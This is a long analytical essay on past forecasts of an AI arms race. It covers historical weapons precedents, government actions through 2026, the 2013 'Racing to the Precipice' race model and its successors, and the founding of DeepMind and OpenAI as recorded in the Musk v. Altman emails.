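The history of nuclear weapons was the obvious precedent, and anyone in 2008 could have looked it up.

| Country | First nuclear test | Years after the United States | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | British and Canadian participation |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | Extensive espionage |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | Had taken part in the Manhattan Project |
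| France | 1960 | 15 | Mostly its own work |
| China | 1964 | 19 | Early technical help from the Soviet Union |

Four other countries had the atomic bomb within twenty years of the United States, despite American secrecy, which is good evidence that a powerful technology spreads beyond its inventor. But even the Soviet Union, with spies inside the Manhattan Project, took four years, so the dates give little reason to expect rivals to be close. Shulman and Armstrong cited the same dates and concluded that such gaps would be long enough for the leader in AI to secure a monopoly, if an intelligence explosion sped up progress enough.

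Other technologies spread faster. The Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite in October 1957, and the United States launched its own less than four months later. Both had been developing large rockets for years, so the United States did not have to start from nothing. The AI companies of 2026 are in a similar position, because they have worked in parallel with much the same methods and chips. A planner in 2008 who looked at several precedents would have found gaps of months to decades, depending a great deal on whether the runner-up had already started.

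The leader may also misjudge how far ahead it is. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the following month. A careful AI project could likewise believe it had four years to spend on safety work when a rival was about to finish.

Countries have also raced against rivals who were not really competing. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. But German officials decided in 1942 against a full-scale attempt. The American project continued even after Allied investigators found evidence in late 1944 that Germany was far from building a bomb.

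In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies warned that the Soviet Union might soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, a National Intelligence Estimate based partly on satellite photographs put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

Governments had already competed over AI in the 1980s. After Japan started its Fifth Generation programme in 1982, the American defence research agency DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about a billion dollars on computing and AI over the next decade. Neither programme produced anything close to AGI, and Japan's was a much smaller threat than many Americans had feared.

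These cases help explain why someone in 2008 could reasonably have dismissed a prediction of an AI arms race, since people had predicted similar races before and some had been imaginary. But even an imaginary rival affects what a government does, as when fear of Germany led to the atomic bomb and fear of Japan led to an AI programme. A planner worried about haste therefore had to consider what governments would believe about one another as well as what they were building.

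Tomasik quotes the political scientist Ted Greenwood, who found in 1986 that no arms control agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology that it wanted and was able to build at the time. Tomasik still took some hope from bans on chemical and biological weapons.

### What governments had done by the end of 2026

By the end of 2026 no government had taken over OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and no known government project had models as capable as theirs. A government could be running a secret programme, but one on that scale would need so many chips and so much electricity that it would be hard to hide.

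Governments have taken part in the race in other ways. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, although it has loosened some of the rules. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. This is the close partnership that Tomasik mentioned as the alternative to control, but the sums are small for such companies. On Parekh's estimate for late 2026, $200 million would be about 0.25 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue.

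In February 2026 the US Defense Department also tried to force Anthropic, a leading developer, to drop its ban on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. When Anthropic refused, the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. The dispute showed that a government has ways of controlling a developer that remains privately owned.

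In China the state's influence is harder to measure. Companies must register many public AI services with regulators, and state bodies hold small stakes with special rights in units of some internet companies, including Alibaba. Still, the best-known Chinese models come from companies that compete with one another for customers.

Many analysts have continued to treat AGI as something countries compete for. Levin (2020) was concerned with the dominance it might give the first nation state to get access. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of the series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that China could become competitive and that every month of the democracies' lead would matter for safety. Elsewhere in the series, he predicted that the American government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. *The Artificial General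 Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, also concentrates on competition between the United States and China.

The old prediction of a government takeover was therefore wrong about 2026, when companies lead AI development, but governments may still end up controlling AGI. So far, governments have been able to buy the companies' models without owning the companies, and seizing one might drive away the researchers who made it valuable. AI also arrived as a series of commercial products, so officials never faced an obvious moment to act. If one company began an intelligence explosion, officials might decide very quickly that the time had come.

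### Which of the six claims they got right

| Claim | What the arms-race writers expected | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Several serious developers at once | Two or more rival states | Right about rivalry, mostly wrong about the rivals |
| Funding in the billions | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Right about the scale, wrong about who would pay |
| Companies rather than states in the lead | Governments would build AGI or take it over | Missed, though Muehlhauser and Salamon included private actors |
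| Rivals close in capability | Gaps of months or years, which an intelligence explosion would widen | Left open |
| Founders who accept the risk arguments | Leaders who are optimistic or careless about the danger | Mostly missed, with de Garis as a partial exception |
| Haste at the cost of precautions | Each competitor has a reason to take more risk | Right about the pressure, but its effects are hard to measure |

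These writers' strongest warning was about haste. They explained why even a competitor that understood the danger might hurry, and their explanation applies to governments and companies alike. By the end of 2013, the risk of haste was certainly actionable. It is harder to say that informed people expected it, because these writers did not reach their views independently. Shulman, Muehlhauser and Salamon all worked with SIAI, and Tomasik drew on Shulman's paper.

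The early warnings of a government arms race were most wrong about who would be racing, although Hanson and Miller had already explained why investors might finance many developers. By the end of 2011, a reader could have formed a fairly good picture of 2026 by combining Hanson's account of rich companies with the risks that Shulman and Armstrong described. In 2012, Muehlhauser and Salamon combined the two ideas in a few lines but did not develop them.

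For SIAI, whether a rival was a government or a company mattered less than the resources it had. A small team could not outspend either the Pentagon or Google, and both might rush. But a planner who relied on the nuclear precedent would still have expected the leader to be years ahead, and would have had no plan for rivals who stayed within months of each other.

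## The 2013 mathematical model of a race between AI teams

In October 2013 the Future of Humanity Institute published *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper that put the worry about haste into mathematical form. It models how much safety a team would give up to finish ahead of its rivals if every team understood the danger and acted in its own interest. Shulman and Armstrong's 2011 outline was about governments, but in the full version the competitors are teams, which could belong to states, companies or anyone else.

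### The rules

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning total safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

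Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and another 0.6. If both choose a safety level of 0.9, the stronger team wins and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. If the weaker team lowers its safety to 0.6, it wins instead, and the chance of disaster rises to 40 per cent. The stronger team then has a reason to lower its own safety.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues noted that enmity could exceed 1 if teams preferred a disaster to a rival's victory, but left that case out of the model.

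The size of µ determines how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 1, the weakest possible team can draw level with the strongest by dropping all its precautions while the strongest keeps all of its. If µ is 10, doing so closes only a tenth of the gap. The technology largely determines µ, but Armstrong and colleagues thought it might help to direct research towards approaches in which skipping precautions gains a team little.

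They then looked for the Nash equilibrium in three cases that differ in what the teams know about capabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research. Organisations knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard AI was or which approach would work, so they could not tell how well placed they were.

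Since all the teams are in the same position, they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε.

The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/µ, however many teams there are. The team's average payoff is s if it wins and (1 − e)s if a rival wins, so winning is worth es more than losing. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × es/µ.

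If the team was going to win anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, the cut also adds ε to the probability that its AI causes a disaster. The expected loss is therefore ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so es/µ = 1/n, which gives

s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, the formula gives a safety level of 1 or more, so every team chooses total safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

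The derivation also shows why extra teams increase the danger in this model. The number of teams affects only what a team loses by cutting safety. With two teams, a team that cuts corners would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has endangered its own victory. With five teams, it would have won only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose but gains just as much from the cut.

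### When teams know their own strength, or everyone's

With private information, each team knows its own capability x but not anyone else's. In equilibrium, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, which is total safety. Weak teams take more risks because they would rarely win otherwise.

Weak teams' risk-taking also puts pressure on strong teams. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the rule is s = x/1.5. A team with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and scores 0.1, while a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.6 and scores 0.3. If every team chose the same safety level, possible scores would span a range of 1. Under this rule they all lie between 0 and one third, so a small cut in safety is three times as likely to take a team past its rival. Even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only 0.67. If the same two teams knew nothing about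 their capabilities, both would choose total safety.

With public information, every team knows every other team's capability. The strongest team always wins, and it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is the enmity between teams. If the lead is larger than e, it chooses total safety. For example, if the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to just under 0.2, for an expected payoff of about 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40 per cent chance of getting half the value of a working AI, which is also worth 0.2. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake, but it would have one if the leader were any more careful.

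The chance of disaster in each case is as follows.

| What the teams know | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) |
| Their own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] |
| Every capability | Δ/e, for the winner | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

The risk formulas change at certain values of µ. With no information, the risk is zero when µ is at least en. With private information, it is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] when µ is at least en − e + 1. With public information, the last term of the formula disappears when µ is below e.

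### From two teams to five

Setting µ to 1 gives these chances of disaster.

| Enmity | What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Their own capability | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | Every capability | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Their own capability | 56% | 72% |
| 0.5 | Every capability | 42% | 67% |

The figure of 42 per cent shows how the calculation works. With two teams and µ = 1, small leads are more likely than large ones, and the probability density of a lead of size Δ is 2(1 − Δ). At an enmity of 0.5 the winner's safety is Δ/0.5, or 2Δ, until the lead reaches 0.5. Beyond that the winner is completely safe. The chance of disaster is therefore the average of 1 − 2Δ over leads between 0 and 0.5:

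∫ (1 − 2Δ) × 2(1 − Δ) dΔ = 2 ∫ (1 − 3Δ + 2Δ²) dΔ = 2 × (0.5 − 0.375 + 0.083) = 0.417.

Lower enmity reduces the risk wherever it isn't already zero. Adding teams raises the risk in every row of the table, but not under all conditions. For example, if µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk under private information from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent. This is because only weak teams take risks when information is private, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

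In the abstract, Armstrong and colleagues claim that danger increases the more teams know about their own and one another's capabilities. This is partly right, because the teams are never safer than when they know nothing. But in the table, public information is safer than private information at an enmity of 0.5, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that this can happen when µ and enmity are low.

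When capability matters more (a higher µ), public information becomes the most dangerous case. Under private information, a reckless winner must be a weak team, which can win only if all the others are weak too, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ. Under public information, the winner is reckless whenever the runner-up is close behind, and the chance of a close finish falls only in proportion to 1/µ. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 4, the risk is zero if neither team knows either capability, 8 per cent if each knows only its own, and 23 per cent if each knows both.

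### What it shows about foresight in 2013

All three authors were close to the single-project strategy. Bostrom had written about singletons for years, and MIRI announced on its website that Shulman had contributed to the paper while a research fellow there. The paper mentions Friendly AI as an example of research on safety precautions. So by October 2013, when Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with three sceptics, people in the same circle considered a race between several teams worth modelling.

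"Racing to the Precipice" models a race between AI teams but does not forecast one. The number of teams is an input, and the paper graphs results for two teams and five without arguing that either number is likely. The paper also does not predict how close the rivals would be. The average gap between the best team and the runner-up is µ/(n + 1), but this follows from the assumption that the capabilities of all n teams are drawn at random from the same range, 0 to µ.

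The rivals in the model all know exactly how dangerous their AI is, and they take risks because they would rather win than lose. This makes them much more like the founders of several companies in the 2026 race than like the careless rivals in most of SIAI's writing. Shulman and Armstrong had argued in 2011 that the most optimistic competitor would take the greatest risk. In the 2013 model, a disaster can be more likely than not even though nobody is too optimistic.

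In one respect, the model is more optimistic than SIAI was. In the model, any team can make its AI completely safe by accepting a lower score, and a team with no rivals would always do so. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build a safe AI, even if they worked slowly. If he was right, removing competition would not be enough to make AI safe.

The model can also be used to test the single-project strategy, although Armstrong and colleagues did not use it that way. Suppose a careful team insists on total safety while its rivals keep to the equilibrium level, with µ = 1, an enmity of 1 and no information. Against one rival, the careful team wins one time in eight. Against four, it wins only once in 15,625 races, because it has to be at least 0.8 more capable than the best of them. A reader at MIRI could have done this calculation in 2013. In this model, the strategy could work only if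 the careful team was far more capable than its rivals, rather than a random draw.

Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between teams, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims and encouraging groups to merge. In the table, merging five teams into two lowers the risk from 80 to 50 per cent when enmity is 1 and the teams have no information. Continued merging would eventually produce a single project by agreement, so no team would have to outrun the others.

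### What the model leaves out

The number of teams in the model is fixed, so a profitable race cannot attract new ones. Teams cannot raise money to improve their capability, and they have no products to sell before the race ends. Each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond later to what the others do. Armstrong and colleagues described the model as simplified and suggested several refinements, including uncertain information, different levels of enmity between different teams and a race that develops over time. In its abstract, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), the journal version, makes its conclusions conditional on the results holding up in more realistic models.

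Some of the 2013 model's findings depend on its assumption that the highest score always wins. Research also involves luck, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker of two states win some of the time. They added a number, m, for how decisive a small lead is. In the 2013 model, m is infinite. They found that public information is riskier than private information only when m is high. In the example they plot, the order changes at m = 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 per cent chance of winning. The 2013 formulas give nearly the same risk, about 49.5 per cent, for both kinds of information in that example. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as having private information.

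When luck helps decide who wins, competitors gain less by cutting corners on safety, especially if they are two states that know they are nearly level. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the "missile gap" of the 1950s to show how secrecy can be the greater danger. The United States could not check Soviet boasts about missiles, and by 1965 it had built more than a thousand of its own.

Income earned during the race can also change the result. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds, with a small reward in each round and a large prize at the end. In its main example, the prize is worth 10,000 and each round 4. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize averages 100 a round, so speed matters most. If it lasts a million rounds, the prize averages only 0.01 a round, and the regular income matters far more. Careless developers work 1.5 times as fast as careful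 ones but may lose everything they have earned. When the chance of this is 60 per cent, careless developers dominate short races and careful ones dominate long races.

So a company with valuable products may have more reason to be careful than a team whose only possible reward is the final prize. But this depends on how soon the company expects the prize. A developer that earns tens of billions of dollars a year may still behave as if it were in a short race if it expects AGI within two years.

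In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also let firms earn profits along the way and change speed at any time. Two firms develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, permanent racing cannot be an equilibrium, because each firm has too much future profit to lose. At intermediate levels of danger, they may race or hold back. Holding back is harder when a firm can hide its latest AI for a while, since it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is nearly the opposite of the 2013 model's warning about information, because the teams in that model could use what they knew about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to check that the rival is keeping to a slower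 pace.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the larger the share each spends on speed. Above a certain number, all of them race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could help explain why people who feared AGI founded companies to build it. When there are few firms, extra money can make AGI safer because they can spend more on safety as well as speed.

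Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how the number of racing companies affects the chance of catastrophe. Gan assumed a 75 per cent chance with three companies, and on that basis estimated 53 per cent with two and 81 per cent with four or five. The differences between these figures are therefore more informative than their levels, but they also depend on other assumptions about the technology and the prize.

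Gan also calculated how much one careful company could reduce the risk in a race among three equals. If one of the three slows almost to a stop, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on making AI more capable from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. A rule that slowed all three to the same pace would lower it to 6 per cent. Like the 2013 paper, Gan takes the number of competitors as given, so the model can be used to estimate the danger from a fourth company but not to explain why anyone would start one.

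## How new competitors appeared between 2010 and 2016

The models of a race take the number of teams as given, but that number grew between 2010 and 2016. The two most important newcomers, DeepMind and OpenAI, both had founders who thought AGI could be catastrophic. A lawsuit has since made many of OpenAI's early emails public, so readers can now compare what its founders wrote privately with what an outsider could have known.

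### DeepMind's founders and investors

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, had known of SIAI's ideas for years. Wei Dai notes in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that Legg first came across the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and that Yudkowsky later provided an introduction to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel was already one of SIAI's main donors. In August 2010 Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke at SIAI's conference, the Singularity Summit.

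Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, became one of DeepMind's first investors, along with Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who began to worry about AI after reading Yudkowsky. Musk said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI and did not expect to profit. An investor may well learn something that way, but the money helps the developer as much as any other investor's would.

In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered disease. When asked how likely a badly designed AI was to wipe people out soon after it reached human level, he said it might be 5 per cent or 50 per cent, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

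DeepMind kept quiet about its work in those years, so most people had never heard of it. But by the end of 2011, SIAI could see that someone who accepted its arguments had founded a company to build AGI.

There was less evidence in 2008, but there was some. De Garis was trying to build an artificial brain while predicting billions of deaths, and SIAI was planning to build the kind of machine it feared. SIAI's plan showed that someone could believe AGI might kill everyone and conclude that he should build it first. SIAI had no good reason to expect that only its own members would reason this way.

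### The 2012 image-recognition result

In autumn 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs. With five guesses per photograph, their network missed the right label 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Neural networks had been out of fashion for years, but much of the field returned to them because of this result.

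Large companies immediately began hiring AI researchers. Google bought the three researchers' new company in March 2013, and Facebook put the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun in charge of a new AI laboratory that December. By the end of 2013, an observer could see that rich companies were competing for the same few people. The Chinese company Baidu joined them in May 2014, when it hired the Stanford researcher Andrew Ng. But most of these companies wanted better image search and speech recognition. To foresee a race to AGI, an observer would also have had to guess that this work would lead to it.

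The result also gave some support to the single-project strategy. Three people at the University of Toronto had beaten everyone else with old ideas and a good design. They trained their network in about a week on two gaming graphics cards, a few hundred dollars' worth of chips. Their success gave little reason to think that AGI would require a trillion-dollar company.

In a June 2017 email to Musk, Sutskever explained why small groups had been able to compete in earlier years. A large computer cluster had let Google run more experiments, but not bigger ones, so a university laboratory could keep up. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment, so the smallest cluster that could compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of court documents and of emails that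 OpenAI released.

### Google buys DeepMind

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind for a reported £400 million, after Facebook had also shown interest. DeepMind had no product to sell. Its founders asked for an ethics board as a condition of the deal, which suggests they still took the danger from AI seriously.

Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 showed that a project with AGI as its stated aim could attract hundreds of millions of pounds. It also showed that a small, safety-minded team that needed money could lose its independence, as DeepMind did after less than four years.

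But the deal did not make a close race look more likely. Google already had some of the best neural-network researchers and more computers than almost anyone, and with DeepMind it looked as if Google might be too far ahead to catch. Someone who favoured a single careful project could even have welcomed the deal, since a team whose founders worried about AGI now had a very rich owner.

Musk saw Google's dominance in AI as a threat. He later testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, with "no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If that was how things looked at the time, the race between equals began partly because people set out to break up what they thought was a monopoly.

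### The Puerto Rico meeting

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, brought together AI researchers and people worried about AGI in Puerto Rico. DeepMind's three founders attended, as did Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Sutskever, who was then at Google. Many attendees signed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and Musk gave $10 million to fund such research.

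The letter made the risks of advanced AI a respectable subject. Mainstream computer scientists had paid them little attention before it appeared, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). GiveWell, a charity evaluator, published the page in August for the Open Philanthropy Project, which was then part of GiveWell. GiveWell was unsure how many of the letter's signatories were really worried about losing control of an advanced AI.

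An informed guest in Puerto Rico had most of the evidence needed to expect several developers. Google owned DeepMind, and Facebook had its own laboratory. The founders of Vicarious, a Californian start-up that wanted to build human-level AI, were there too. Nobody outside a small circle could have predicted OpenAI, which Musk and Sutskever had helped to start by the end of the year.

### "Someone other than Google"

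On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he added, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, run through a non-profit so that the technology would belong to the world, and thought it could attract many of the top 50 or so people.

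The argument in Altman's email is very close to the argument for the single-project strategy, with Google as the dangerous rival. The email is good evidence for the critics who say SIAI should have expected its argument to persuade others, including people with far more money.

Altman, by contrast, told Musk in June that the laboratory should build general AI before anyone else did and then use it for "individual empowerment". He thought the safest future was one in which many people shared the power of AI. He wanted to start with seven to ten people. A board of five, including Musk and himself, would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

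*All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, 2026) describes evidence from the 2026 trial, including an October 2015 exchange in which Altman proposed a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Musk answered that he didn't want to fund something that turned out to go in the wrong direction. In November, Musk suggested the name "Freemind" to contrast with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach" and called AI potentially the biggest near-term existential threat.

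The founders hoped to compete without making the competition worse. Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk that he wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group and shift the discussion towards humanity winning rather than any one company. But in the same exchange Musk insisted on announcing a billion dollars of funding, because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending.

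OpenAI was bidding against DeepMind for staff before it opened. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI was announced, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone he had hired. He asked Musk's permission to raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. That afternoon Musk told the new staff that compared with their rivals they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", but that he liked the odds.

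Salaries give some idea of how far the field had outgrown MIRI. In February 2016 Brockman wrote that Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's researchers about $1.25 million a year. GiveWell had put MIRI's entire annual budget at about $1 million.

### What the trial settled

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning its non-profit purpose. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland rejected his claims. It found that he had sued too late and did not rule on whether his complaint was justified (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal (AP, 2026, *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*).

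Musk's testimony is weaker evidence than the emails. He told the jury that Google's co-founder Larry Page had said it would be fine if AI wiped out humanity, as long as the AI survived, and had called Musk a "speciesist" for objecting. Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes him as saying that OpenAI exists because of this insult. He was describing the argument more than ten years later, in a lawsuit against his former partners, though he may well remember it correctly. In the emails, Altman was the first to suggest the laboratory, and Musk's first reply was only that it was probably worth a conversation.

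The emails are a biased record, because each side chose documents that helped its case and some passages are still redacted. But the people writing them in 2015 could not have tailored them to fit the race of 2026.

### Could joining the race have helped?

The 2013 race model offers a rough test of Altman's reasoning. With µ = 1, an enmity of 1 and no information about capabilities, a team with no rivals takes every precaution, while two competing teams create a 50 per cent risk of disaster. The test assumes that Google, if left alone, would build a working AI and misuse it with probability d, and that OpenAI would never misuse one and would win half the time.

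If OpenAI stays out, the chance of a bad outcome is d. If it joins, the chance is r + (1 − r)d/2, where r is the risk of disaster in the race. Joining is therefore better only if

r < d/(2 − d).

When r is 50 per cent, d has to be above two thirds. On these assumptions, a founder who thought Google had a 40 per cent chance of misusing AGI should have stayed out.

The founders could have disputed the assumptions. If Google would have been careless even without a rival, as Musk feared after talking to Page, there was less to lose by competing with it. And if Facebook was going to race Google anyway, OpenAI would have raised the number of teams from two to three and the risk from 50 to 67 per cent, a smaller increase than from zero to 50. Nobody makes this comparison in the released emails, but the founders may have discussed it by phone, which one commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* says powerful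 people often prefer for sensitive matters.

### Warnings in 2015 and 2016

At its launch, OpenAI promised to share its research widely. Six days later, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a popular blog, published "Should AI Be Open?". He imagined a race between Dr Good, who wants his AI to be safe, and Dr Amoral, who doesn't think about safety. Dr Amoral has less work to do, so he wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would join Dr Good and make the race unfair in his favor. Alexander thought that giving everyone the same technology would destroy that hope.

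The essay reached OpenAI's founders quickly. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court documents sent it to Musk and warned him that openness might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the email, and Sutskever replied within an hour. He accepted that if AI improved suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open research could help an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup."

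So the warning affected what the founders planned to publish, but it doesn't seem to have made them reconsider whether to compete.

Bostrom analysed the same problem in a 2016 paper, "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development". He thought openness would mostly do good in the short term, and that sharing safety methods and goals was probably good in the long term too. But sharing source code and scientific results could narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrived. The winner's lead might then be too small for it to use any safety method that slowed it down. For example, a project with a three-month lead couldn't take a precaution that added six months and still finish first.

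Bostrom's paper describes something much closer to the race of 2026 than the multipolar chapter in his 2014 book does, because it deals with a tight contest before AGI exists. By the end of 2016, anyone following the subject could have read a careful account of why close rivals were dangerous. But Bostrom described a close race as a possibility and did not claim that it would happen.

Open Philanthropy was more concerned about rivalry between countries. GiveWell warned that if one nation expected another to gain a military advantage from AI, this could destabilize relations between them, including nuclear deterrence. Its adviser Dario Amodei suggested that this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI. Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and co-founded Anthropic in 2021.

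In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would transform the world within 20 years. The following March his organisation promised OpenAI $30 million, and he joined its board to influence its approach to safety. Like Tallinn and Musk at DeepMind, he hoped to make a developer more careful by supporting it.

### What OpenAI's founders expected

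OpenAI's founders expected a race with DeepMind. In February 2016, a few weeks after DeepMind announced a program that could beat a professional at the board game Go, Musk wrote that the company's chance of building what he called "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. He wanted OpenAI to work with great urgency. Three days later he said DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress.

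They also thought that several developers might be safer than one. In March 2016 Brockman wrote in a draft answer to a journalist that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. Yudkowsky had considered a similar possibility in 2008 but thought it more likely that the first AI past some threshold would determine the outcome, and OpenAI's strategy depended on his being at least partly wrong.

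However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Sutskever, still held views on money and ideas somewhat like SIAI's. In a February 2016 email to Musk, which OpenAI (2024) later published, he wrote that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing. He thought that powerful ideas came from top people, and that massive computer clusters were well worth having but less important. Sutskever had helped to produce the 2012 result and knew as much about neural networks as almost anyone. Since he believed this in 2016, SIAI was not foolish to hold a similar belief in 2008.

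He changed his mind within eighteen months. In July 2017 he wrote that neural networks had been the right approach all along and had only needed modern hardware. Several ideas were still missing, but he expected researchers to find them if they had enough computing power. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two main AI groups, had around 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought the hardware for AGI might eventually cost less than $10 billion. By Parekh's estimate, OpenAI has since committed about 75 times that amount to computing power.

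The same month, Musk sent his colleagues an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Brockman replied with a path for OpenAI from non-profit to company to "government project", with two question marks as the date for the last step. Like Shulman and Tomasik, he assumed the state would eventually step in.

Brockman and Sutskever were also uneasy about Musk. Distrust of whoever might win had helped to create OpenAI, and by September 2017 it was dividing the founders. That month the two reminded Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship. They wrote that they shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, but that Musk's terms for a new company would let him become a dictator himself if he chose to. Musk left the board in February 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

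In its draft charter of April 2018, OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. If a safety-conscious project with good values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

The founders did not foresee how close the race would be. In January 2018 Musk told them that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure relative to Google. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, agreed that OpenAI could not raise enough money. He pointed out that anyone could copy a published method almost at once. Hanson had expected copying to help those who were behind, but Karpathy thought it would mostly help Google, which could use OpenAI's ideas on a larger scale.

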